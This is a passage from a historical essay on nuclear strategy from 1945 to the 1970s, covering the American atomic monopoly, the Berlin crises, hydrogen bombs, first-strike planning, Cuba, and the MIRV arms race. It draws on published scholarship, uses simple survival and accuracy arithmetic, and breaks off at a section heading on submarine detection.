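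Another reply to Quester is that Japan is a poor comparison, because it was already losing its war, while the Soviet Union had just won one. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised containment, argued that Soviet leaders were more patient than Hitler because they expected history to favor them. A firm West could therefore block their expansion and wait for the Soviet system to weaken. On this view, a later war with the Soviet Union was fairly unlikely even if the United States did nothing drastic.

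In *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, a review of Quester's book, Blackwell notes that Quester himself judged preventive war to be "much less than the once-and-for-all solution". Other countries could still have learned to make bombs, and the United States might have had to threaten or attack them too.

The long peace between the superpowers since 1949 favors Kennan, but it does not settle the argument, because a bad gamble can still turn out well. Quester acknowledges that a future nuclear war would make the case for acting in the 1940s look much stronger. He is right that the option deserved careful study, but given the evidence about Soviet resistance, such a study probably would not have supported an ultimatum.

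### Confronting a country that has the bomb

The United States could also have used its monopoly for smaller purposes, such as winning diplomatic disputes. Both the United States and other nuclear states have a mixed record of doing this. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) counts sixteen wars between nuclear and nonnuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. These totals don't show which kind of war was more likely, because the number of opportunities for each differed, but they do show that a nuclear monopoly doesn't reliably keep nonnuclear states from fighting.

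Avey argues that using nuclear weapons has drawbacks even for a country that faces no nuclear retaliation. It may destroy what the country is fighting for, harm its friends, turn neutral countries against it, or encourage others to build bombs. A nuclear state will therefore hold back unless the danger it faces outweighs those drawbacks. Its opponent can exploit this by keeping the danger small, for example by fighting for a limited goal.

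Surprisingly, this implies that a country with a weak army can fight a nuclear power with less risk of a nuclear attack, because it poses little threat, so countries with strong armies have to be more careful. In Avey's data, the typical gap in income per person between the two sides is three to five times larger in wars with one nuclear side than in wars with none. This fits the theory, although the United States, which was much richer than almost everyone it fought, accounts for several of the most lopsided wars.

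The Soviet Union counts as a strong opponent in Avey's theory because it had a large army in Europe. The theory therefore predicts that Stalin would avoid any move that threatened Western Europe as a whole.

### The Berlin blockade

In 1948 the United States, Britain and France were preparing to combine their occupation zones into a West German state. Stalin feared that it would join an alliance against him. On 24 June, a few days after the Western powers announced a new currency, Soviet forces cut the road, rail and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin hoped to make the Western powers reconsider their plans for Germany or leave the city.

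The American monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, but the Soviet Union carried it out carefully. American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year. Soviet forces could have jammed the radars that guided them, but did not, and Soviet officials kept working with Western ones at the center that managed the air routes. The Soviets also allowed a good deal of food and coal into the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. Avey reports that historians have found no sign of Soviet preparations for a wider war. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for a conference on Germany. The West kept its access to Berlin, and the creation of a West German state went ahead.

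It is unclear how much the atomic bomb contributed to Soviet restraint during the Berlin blockade. In July 1948 Truman sent sixty B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but none could carry atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union probably knew this. It had been cautious before the bombers arrived and did not noticeably change its behavior afterward. Stalin may also have left the airlift's planes alone because both sides at first doubted that they could feed Berlin. The Soviet Union was also still recovering from the Second World War and had good reasons to avoid another world war against the United States, whose economy was almost three times as large.

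Still, Soviet leaders took the bomb seriously in private. On 30 June, six days after the blockade began, they approved new air defenses, especially for Moscow. Gromyko recalled that the general staff had worried about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do to Soviet cities. Stalin said after the 1949 test that if his own bomb had come a year or so later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union. Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American atomic attack when they made decisions about Berlin. The monopoly probably helped keep the crisis limited, but the evidence for this is their general fears and their behavior.

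### Eastern Europe and the limits of pressure

Other disputes from these years suggest where the monopoly might have helped:

| Dispute | Soviet aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, August 1945 | An occupation zone in the north | Truman refused, and Stalin dropped the demand |
| Iran, 1946 | To keep troops there after the agreed deadline in March | Soviet troops left by May |
| Turkey, 1946 | A share in controlling the straits to the Black Sea | Turkey refused with Western support, and the demand lapsed |
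| Eastern Europe, 1945 to 1948 | Governments under Soviet control | The Soviet Union got them, including in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 |
| Berlin, 1948 to 1949 | To stop a West German state or force the West out of the city | Neither happened |

The Soviet Union mostly failed to gain new territory or influence where its troops were absent, and mostly kept control where they were present. The exception is Iran, where Soviet troops were present but withdrew. We would expect this pattern if the bomb was better at discouraging new moves than at reversing old ones. But conventional forces and geography could have produced most of it without the bomb. American troops already occupied Japan, for example, and the Soviet army occupied most of Eastern Europe.

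Attempts to exploit the monopoly in negotiations may have backfired. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more willing to compromise, but it took a hard line. According to Holloway, Stalin had adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he thought any sign of weakness would invite more pressure. Holloway argues that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise.

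This makes it less likely that Russell's ultimatum would have worked without a war. A leader who would not give way over the details of a peace settlement, for fear of looking weak, would probably not have let foreigners run his mines and atomic plants. He might have agreed only after war had begun and he had lost a few cities.

### Could not, would not, or did not know

The United States did not enforce its atomic monopoly partly because it lacked the power, partly because it lacked the will, and partly because its leaders mistakenly believed they had plenty of time. The evidence for these three explanations differs.

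American intelligence mistakenly expected the monopoly to last until about 1953, which gave the government less reason to take a desperate step. But if this belief had been the main restraint, the news in September 1949 of the Soviet test should have changed the decision. The United States had at least 170 bombs, while the Soviet Union had used its only one in the test. Even American officials, who overestimated the Soviet stockpile, expected it to reach only 10 to 20 bombs by the middle of 1950. Truman still chose to build more weapons instead of attacking.

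Lack of power is a better explanation, especially for 1946 and 1947. The shortages of bombs and troops, and the Harmon report's low estimate of what bombing could achieve, suggest that trying to enforce the monopoly would probably have failed. But they don't fully explain why the government didn't try, since it had chosen not to build more bombs and few officials knew how small the stockpile was. In October 1946, according to an aide's diary, Truman guessed there were no more than half a dozen bombs, but thought that was enough to win a war.

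The evidence for a lack of will is strongest for Truman himself. In July 1948 he told Lilienthal that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. But that September he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, and told his secretary of defense that he would use them if he had to. He still refused to start a war. This reluctance was widespread enough that generals who disagreed tended to speak carefully, and Anderson lost his command for speaking too openly.

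However, a state's will to enforce a monopoly depends partly on its power to do so. Bostrom points out that states rarely gamble everything for a chance of a much larger gain, and that conquering the world with atomic bombs would have done enormous human and political harm. A country that could disarm everyone else without killing anybody would be much more tempted, but Truman never had that option. Enforcing the monopoly in the 1940s would have meant destroying cities, probably losing Western Europe for a time, and then trying to control a ruined country of nearly 200 million people. His moral objections and the military difficulties therefore reinforced each other, and it is impossible to know whether he would have kept to his objections if the difficulties had been much smaller.

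## Hydrogen bombs and nuclear superiority, 1950 to 1962

The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States still had superiority. Truman tried to keep it by building more atomic bombs and ordering work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

### The race to a hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the hydrogen bomb program on 31 January 1950, against the recommendation of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers. The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, thought the bomb would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and that a large stock of atomic bombs could deter the Soviet Union from using one. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union would probably build hydrogen bombs whatever the United States did. Soviet physicists were already working on designs.

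In 1950 nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. The early American idea was to ignite one end of a tube of liquid hydrogen with an atomic bomb and let the reaction burn along it, but calculations showed that the fuel would lose heat too quickly. In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found the two-stage design, with a fission trigger and a separate package of fuel. The device that tested this design in November 1952 weighed about 80 tons, including the equipment that kept its fuel cold, and was too big for any aircraft to carry. It yielded about 10 megatons and destroyed the Pacific island it stood on.

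The Soviet bomb of August 1953 had one stage. In Andrei Sakharov's design, ordinary explosives compressed a fission core wrapped in alternating layers of uranium and solid fusion fuel. The bomb yielded about 400 kilotons and was small enough for a bomber to carry. But ordinary explosives can compress only so much material, so a single-stage bomb can't yield much more than a megaton, while a two-stage bomb has no obvious limit.

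In March 1954 the United States tested a two-stage bomb with solid fuel. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Soviet physicists worked out the two-stage design that spring, and a Soviet aircraft dropped a two-stage bomb with a yield of 1.6 megatons in November 1955. An American crew first dropped one in May 1956 and missed the target by about four miles.

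A miss of four miles mattered much less with such a weapon. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. A 10-megaton bomb is about 670 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so it destroys buildings nearly nine times as far away and over about 76 times the area. American planners no longer needed very accurate maps or several bombs to destroy a large city. A Navy officer who heard the Air Force's bomber command describe its plans in March 1954 came away thinking that the Soviet Union would be a "smoking, radiating ruin" within two hours. Five years earlier, the Harmon committee had expected far less destruction.

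Hydrogen bombs also made long-range missiles worth building, because even an inaccurate missile carrying one could destroy a city. Sakharov recalled that his weight estimate for a heavy successor to the single-stage Soviet bomb of 1953 determined the size of the R-7 rocket. The successor failed, but the oversized rocket could lift Sputnik.

The United States' lead in two-stage bombs did not restore its nuclear monopoly. By 1953 the Soviet Union had perhaps 120 ordinary atomic bombs. Few of its aircraft could reach the United States, but many could reach London or Paris.

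### The 1952 proposal to forgo the first test

Some American scientists wanted to stop before the first two-stage test. In April 1952 Acheson, by then secretary of state, appointed a panel on disarmament under Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, a future CIA director. The panel proposed postponing the November test and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither side would test a hydrogen bomb.

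The panel argued that such a ban would need no inspectors on Soviet soil, because each country could detect the other's large explosions from outside. A successful American test would prove that the bomb was possible and make the Soviet Union hurry to build its own. The debris might also give Soviet scientists clues to the design. Once both sides had them, hydrogen bombs would favor the Soviet Union in one respect, because the United States and its allies had more large cities to lose. The American lead in atomic bombs was big enough to make waiting fairly safe.

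Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning and a main author of NSC 68, opposed the proposed ban. He expected the Soviet Union to use it to catch up in the laboratory and then break it. He also thought an American hydrogen bomb might frighten the Soviet government into accepting disarmament. Acheson and the secretary of defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal and would almost certainly have rejected it.

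Nitze was wrong about disarmament, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb the next summer. The panel was probably wrong about the debris, because Soviet scientists seem to have lacked equipment good enough to learn much from it. A ban would also have had to stop the Soviet single-stage bomb, which was well advanced by late 1952, and Stalin had little reason to give it up. Still, the United States would have lost very little by making the offer. Neither country could have trusted a two-stage bomb without testing it, so a Soviet violation would have been obvious, and the United States had a device ready to test in response.

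### Warheads and bombers

The panel's final report, in January 1953, predicted that American superiority would soon lose its value. Once the Soviet Union had "enough" bombs to wreck American cities, it would hardly matter how many more the United States had. The American stockpile grew enormously anyway:

| | American weapons | Soviet weapons | American bombers | Soviet long-range bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
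| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 264 | 0 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | About 1,300 | A few |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | About 1,700 | 100 to 150 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | About 1,300 | 138 |

The American weapon counts are official, but the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The bomber figures come from different counts, and another American total for 1962 is nearly 1,600. The Soviet column leaves out several hundred medium bombers, which could have reached the United States only by refueling or flying one-way missions. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build several hundred long-range bombers by 1960, an overestimate much like the later missile gap.

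The American lead in weapons grew from 294 to more than 22,000, while the ratio of American to Soviet weapons fell from 60:1 to about 8:1. The totals are hard to explain on military grounds. According to Norris, an Army general told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that his service needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. The Air Force eventually bought 2,041 B-47s and 744 B-52s, its main bombers of the period. Norris blames the buildup on rivalry among the services and a belief that better technology would bring security, although the Soviet Union eventually matched each advance.

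Most of these weapons could not have crossed an ocean. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, lists the long-range forces of October 1962:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 203 | 36 |
| Long-range bombers | 1,306 | 138 |
| Weapons on those bombers | 3,104 | 392 |
| Submarine missiles | 144 | 72 |

Schwarz puts the American advantage at about nine to one, but with one warhead per missile, the figures add up to 3,451 weapons against 500, or about seven to one.

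### Why a few survivors are enough

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and its rival destroys 95 percent of them in a surprise attack. If half of the remaining ten reach their targets, the attacker loses five cities. In 1960 the five largest American cities had about 17 million people.

| Weapons before the attack | Left if 90 percent are destroyed | Left if 95 percent are destroyed | Left if 99 percent are destroyed |
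|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 20 |

The Soviet Union had about 25 nuclear weapons in 1951, 200 in 1955 and 2,500 in 1961, so its stockpile covered the table's full range in ten years.

These are averages, and an attacker hoping to escape retaliation must destroy every weapon. If each of the 200 has an independent 5 percent chance of surviving, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500. Even if each weapon had only a 0.1 percent chance of surviving, there would be almost a one in five chance that at least one would survive.

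More weapons help the attacker only up to a point. If one warhead has a 78 percent chance of destroying a bomber base, two have a 95 percent chance and three a 99 percent chance. But a thousand extra warheads do nothing against a base the attacker has not located, a bomber already in the air or a submarine at sea. Intelligence and surprise therefore mattered more than the size of the stockpile.

Many scholars concluded that a small force able to survive an attack makes superiority meaningless. *Rethinking the Bomb* points out that the United States nevertheless tried for a decade and a half after 1949 to stay far ahead in deliverable weapons, and accepted equal numbers only reluctantly. This is good evidence that American leaders wanted superiority, but they could have been mistaken about what it would bring them. The scholars' argument also leaves out one reason they had for wanting it.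 They had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first, and the promise was more believable if the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet reply, for example to ten cities rather than a hundred, though losing even ten would be a catastrophe.

### First-strike plans in 1961

The Berlin crisis of 1961 forced the American government to consider what it could do with its nuclear superiority. In June Khrushchev demanded a settlement by December that would end the Western position in West Berlin. If the Soviet army blocked the roads to the city and defeated the small Western force sent to open them, the next step in American plans was general nuclear war.

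The plan for that war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) describes its purpose as attacking strategic targets in the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", so China would be hit even if it had stayed out of the war. The United States could launch nearly 900 bombers and missiles carrying almost 1,500 weapons with an hour's warning, and about 2,300 carrying 3,400 with 28 hours' warning. According to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), the military chiefs expected the full attack to kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union, about half the population, as well as 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

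Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working at the White House, looked for something less terrible. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, asked whether killing half the Soviet population was "an appropriate next step after the repulse of a three-division attack". He proposed studying a small surprise attack on the weapons that could reach the United States. His calculation went as follows:

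1. The essential targets were 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases where bombers could refuel on the way, and 8 missile sites with two aiming points each. That made 88 aiming points.
2. The refueling bases could wait about an hour, which left 62 for the first wave.
3. Twenty-one of the 62 were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough.
4. If a quarter of the aircraft failed on the way, the United States would have to send 55.

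The bombers would spread out, fly in low under Soviet radar and drop their first bombs within fifteen minutes of one another. Kaysen thought the raid might kill between 500,000 and a million people. The United States would hold back most of its force and threaten to attack Soviet cities if the Soviet Union retaliated against American ones.

He saw a "fair probability" of substantial success but warned that the Soviet Union might have unknown missile sites, bombers might have moved to other airfields, and submarines might be at sea. The first wave would also leave the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe untouched, and the United States would have to deal with those too.

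One of Kaysen's own estimates gave the Soviet Union 120 heavy bombers, 400 medium bombers and 52 ICBMs, carrying 1,332 weapons. Even a raid that destroyed 95 percent of those weapons would have left about 67, or 27 if the medium bombers are not counted. New intelligence later that month sharply lowered the estimate of Soviet ICBMs, but bombers carried most of the weapons.

President Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask his generals about it. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) lists his questions, including whether the United States could spare cities and leave China out, and whether a limited first strike was feasible. On 20 September General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, advised him that if nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. Kennedy did not comment, but asked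 how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. The answer was up to three hours if the crews were on routine standby, but five to ten minutes if they were on alert with the missiles fueled.

That difference was a serious problem for any plan to strike during a crisis. The attack would work best when the Soviet Union did not expect it, but Kennedy would have considered it only after fighting had begun in Germany, when Soviet crews were most likely to be ready. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reports that former Soviet generals and officials recalled consistently fearing an American first strike in a crisis.

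In October, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended SIOP-62 and tacitly rejected Kaysen's alternative. This left Kennedy with the plan for a massive strike and a strong reason to avoid having to use it.

The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) reproduces a record of a July 1961 briefing to Kennedy. According to the article, some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that the American lead in missiles might make a successful first strike possible in late 1963. The group that gave the briefing normally studied Soviet attacks on the United States, so it is unclear how far the record describes an American plan. The American lead in ICBMs was large by late 1963, but more Soviet weapons could have survived an attack than before.

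### Does superiority win crises?

Superiority might still be useful without a war if it makes the other side give way. Political scientists use the term *compellence* for making an opponent do something, such as withdraw its troops, as opposed to deterring it from acting. Two studies in the same journal issue in 2013 reached opposite conclusions about whether nuclear weapons help countries compel their opponents.

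In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. If *V* is the value of winning the dispute and *C* is the harm a nuclear war would do, a government should accept a risk of war of up to about *V*/*C*. If both sides value winning equally but war would do the weaker side twice as much harm, the stronger side can accept twice the risk and should win more often. The argument is much weaker if leaders regard even the smaller harm as unbearable.

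*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are especially poor tools of compellence. They can't seize a disputed territory or free hostages, and, as Avey also argues, using them would do the attacker more harm than most disputes are worth. An opponent who understands this won't believe the threat. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) presents the evidence at greater length.

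| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52, counting each side of a crisis between two nuclear states separately | 242 pairs of states in 210 threats, from 1918 to 2001 |
| Success means | The state achieved its basic goals | The target met every demand, and the challenger used no force |
| Main result | Superior states won 54 percent of the time, inferior states 4 percent | Threats by nuclear states worked 20 percent of the time, other threats 32 percent |

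Kroenig's result held after he controlled for conventional strength and for the kinds of states that get into nuclear crises. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter by Kroenig, estimates that the superior side was more than ten times as likely to succeed as the other.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistical model also controlled for the stakes and the conventional balance. It predicted a 41 percent chance of success for a nonnuclear challenger and 29 percent for a nuclear one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger arsenals did not improve the odds either. Looser definitions of success, such as counting partial compliance or accepting fewer than 100 deaths, also did not show a nuclear advantage.

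Each study has weaknesses. Kroenig's 52 cases are 26 pairs of states, each counted from both sides, and they come from only about twenty crises. Higgins's *Survivability Not Superiority* reanalyzed the data and found that the result depended heavily on the coding of cases and the choice of model. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the entries in the crisis database Kroenig drew on contain no coercive threat. For example, the database counts an American-supported hostage rescue in the Congo in 1964 as a Soviet defeat, though the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union.

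Sechser and Fuhrmann's data have a different problem. By a count of the listed cases, they include only seven threats between nuclear states. Three succeeded: the Soviet threat to Britain over Suez in 1956, and the American threats to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and 1970. The four failures were three Soviet threats to China and one Indian threat to Pakistan. Without the India-Pakistan case, in which the arsenals were roughly similar, the side with more weapons won three times out of six. This is close to Kroenig's 54 percent, but six cases are too few to prove much. The study is much better evidence about nuclear states facing nonnuclear ones, where even a monopoly did not seem to help.

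Neither study fully solves the problem of selection bias. A government that expects to lose may give way before anyone makes a threat, and the data leave out that success. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this statistically, and showed that nuclear states did not make unusually demanding threats. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of the debate have underestimated the problem. They argue that governments usually consider the nuclear balance before they enter a crisis, so the balance can't predict who will win it. They expect the balance to matter more when a nuclear threat takes the target by surprise, as with Japan in 1945. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises differ too much for one average to describe them all.

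### Cuba and Berlin

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect its communist government and to reduce the American advantage cheaply, since he had plenty of medium-range missiles and few ICBMs. About three dozen Soviet missiles in Cuba would roughly double the number of land-based missiles that could hit the United States. The United States had similarly stationed 60 missiles in Britain, 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey after Sputnik to reassure its allies, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

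American aircraft photographed the sites on 14 October. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and prepared to invade. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove them. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to take the American missiles out of Turkey.

Both studies count this as an American success, though Sechser and Fuhrmann call the effect of nuclear weapons in it ambiguous. Neither study's result depends on this case. With one win fewer, the states with nuclear superiority in Kroenig's study would still have won half the time.

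The leaders' statements at the time favor Sechser and Fuhrmann. On the first day of the discussions, Kennedy said the Soviet Union already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He rejected his generals' advice to bomb the missile sites, and he did not retaliate when a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) rely on this caution in calling superiority "a fool's gambit". In 1982 six of Kennedy's former advisers wrote that nuclear superiority had not been critical, and gave more credit to American conventional strength around Cuba. Nitze, who took part in the same meetings, thought that both had mattered.

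Kennedy had good reason to be cautious. By Schwarz's figures, a strike that destroyed 95 percent of Soviet long-range weapons would have left 25. The Americans also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had about a hundred shorter-range nuclear weapons, some of which they might have used against an invasion.

However, American superiority could have frightened Khrushchev even if it did not reassure Kennedy. Schwarz describes Khrushchev as acutely aware of the American advantage, and a war would have been even worse for his country than for the United States. This may have made him more willing to settle. But he already knew about the imbalance when he sent the missiles, so it did not deter him from sending them, and it was one of his reasons for doing so.

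The Cuban crisis does not show how much nuclear superiority mattered by itself, because the United States also had conventional superiority there. Berlin in 1961 is a better test, because the Soviet Union had the stronger army there and the United States had the larger nuclear force. Khrushchev built a wall around West Berlin in August and dropped his deadline in October. The Western powers stayed in the city but did nothing to remove the wall. American nuclear superiority may have helped protect what the West already held, but it did not force the Soviet Union to undo anything. Because the Soviet Union did withdraw its missiles from Cuba, the difference suggests that American conventional strength contributed a good deal to that result.

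The success in Cuba did not give the United States a lasting strategic advantage either. Soviet leaders resolved not to face another crisis from such a weak position. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. Within seven years, the Soviet Union had as many ICBMs as the United States.

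## Multiple warheads and submarine hunting: leads aimed at the enemy's deterrent

By 1969 the Soviet Union had as many ICBMs as the United States, many of them in underground silos, and its missile submarines had begun to patrol the Atlantic. More missiles of the same kind could no longer give either side much advantage. A nuclear lead could bring dominance only if it took away the other side's second-strike capability, so that the leader could attack without losing its own cities. The technologies that might have done this were accurate missiles with several warheads each, ways of finding submarines, and defenses to shoot down any missiles that survived the attack.

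### Why multiple warheads favor the attacker

A missile with MIRVs carries a small stage, often called a bus, on top of its main rocket. After the main engines burn out, the bus points itself at the first target and releases a warhead. It then changes its speed and direction slightly and releases the next one on a different path. The targets can be a hundred miles or more apart.

Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo, and each warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying it. Both will fail 25 percent of the time, so the attacker destroys 75 percent of the silos it aims at. If each missile has one warhead, 100 missiles can attack 50 silos and destroy about 37. With three warheads each, the same 100 missiles can attack 150 silos and destroy about 112. If both sides start with 200 missiles, the results are:

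| Warheads per missile | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Defender's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 37 | 100 | 163 |
| 3 | 100 | 112 | 100 | 88 |

With single warheads, the attacker ends up behind because it uses more missiles than it destroys, but with three warheads per missile it ends up ahead. With ten per missile, it would need only 40 missiles to attack all 200 silos, and would have 160 left against the defender's 50.

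The defender could have done the same by firing first. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's former national security adviser, made this point in 1983 in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. Multiple warheads gave the attacker an advantage even when both sides had equal numbers of missiles and warheads, so an agreement to keep the numbers equal would make neither side safe.

A silo with ten warheads is also a tempting target. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, contrasts it with a submarine carrying the same warheads, which does not invite attack if the enemy can't find it. Multiple warheads on submarines may still make the other side more afraid of a first strike.

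### Accuracy

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its *circular error probable*, or CEP, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. If *R* is the distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo, the chance that one warhead destroys it is

1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

When the CEP equals *R*, the chance is 50 percent. Halving the CEP makes *R*/CEP equal to 2, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. To get the same improvement from a bigger explosion, the attacker would have to double *R*, which takes about eight times the yield. Against silos, better guidance, which came largely from better electronics, was therefore much more useful than bigger bombs. At 94 percent, the attacker in the example could aim one warhead at each silo and destroy about 188 of the 200 with 67 three-warhead missiles.

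The formula also shows how much a small error in intelligence can matter. In the late 1970s, Americans often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with 210 of its own 1,400. With ten warheads each, those 210 missiles could put two warheads on nearly every American silo. In 1981 American intelligence thought such an attack could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman missiles, the main American ICBMs. It estimated the CEP of the newest Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 meters.

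Pavel Podvig found the Soviet test results in an archive and reports in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the real figure was 350 to 400 meters or slightly worse. The table shows how this changes the outcome of an attack on 1,000 silos if every missile works and *R* is 260 meters, a value chosen to reproduce the American estimate.

| CEP | One warhead destroys the silo | Two warheads destroy the silo | Silos left out of 1,000 |
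|---|---|---|---|
| 250 meters (American estimate) | 53 percent | 78 percent | 220 |
| 400 meters (Soviet tests) | 25 percent | 44 percent | 560 |
| 700 meters (earlier Soviet MIRVs) | 9 percent | 17 percent | 830 |

An error of 150 meters more than doubles the number of survivors. In his own calculation, which uses the actual mix of Soviet missiles, Podvig finds that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

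Even an accurate attack on the silos would have left the American submarines and bombers. According to a 1980 American estimate, these could have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value. In 1983 a presidential commission concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible.

### The American lead in MIRVs

The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union. They were a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles, and could overwhelm the missile defenses the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing papers, says the new Minuteman III would raise the number of Minuteman warheads from about 1,100 to 2,100.

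Some officials wanted to ban MIRVs before either side deployed them. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, warned that limiting some weapons and leaving others unrestricted would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency expected that by 1978 the largest Soviet missiles would be able to carry eight warheads each (Kieninger, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, 2016).

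Nixon was not persuaded. In May 1972, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBMs and the United States with 1,054, but it did not limit warheads. The White House calculated that American missiles on land and at sea could carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for Soviet missiles. Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

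He was right about the total, but the lead in ICBM warheads disappeared. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so they could carry more:

| Missile | Warheads in the main MIRV version |
|---|---|
| Minuteman III (American) | 3 |
| SS-17 (Soviet) | 4 |
| SS-19 (Soviet) | 6 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 8, later 10 |

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed ICBMs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year. By 1979 these missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads, while the whole American ICBM force had about 2,200. The gap kept growing, and Edward Rowny, an American general and arms negotiator, later put the count at about 6,000 Soviet warheads to 2,000 American ones.

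The American monopoly on MIRVs was never very useful. The United States finished deploying its MIRVed ICBMs in the mid-1970s, about when the Soviet Union began to field its own, so *L* and *P* in the window formula *L* + *D* − *P* were both about five years. *D* was zero because the Soviet Union could already retaliate with its older missiles, so the window was about zero.

### Judging the decision

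Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, is skeptical. He argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that everyone important in the decision knew MIRVs would lead to more warheads and vulnerable silos, but thought going without them would be worse. Smith's warnings support Krepon's argument.

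Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, still defended the decision in 1985. The Soviet Union had been building 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and a Congress tired of the Vietnam War would not pay for more American ones. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs "a truly fateful decision" that had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviet Union to accept it.

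It is uncertain whether a ban was possible. An official advisory committee told Nixon that the United States could monitor a ban on flight tests from outside the Soviet Union, so cheating was probably not the main obstacle. Kissinger wrote in the 1983 *Time* essay that the Soviet Union had ignored American hints about a ban. Arms Control Wonk (2009) finds this "a bit disingenuous" and asks why anyone would only hint at something so important. The two sides exchanged proposals in 1970. The American proposal required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet proposal allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

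A test ban would have left the United States with a design it had already flown and the Soviet Union with nothing comparable, so Moscow had a good reason to refuse. But the United States had little to lose by proposing a ban without inspections. With a ban in place, it would have kept its submarines and bombers, and its silos would have been safer.

The United States later used negotiations to reduce the Soviet advantage. The START treaty of 1991 halved the number of SS-18s, the largest Soviet missiles. Both governments said the treaty would strengthen stability, but *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each had its own idea of stability and used it to promote its own arms control agenda.

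### Listening for submarines

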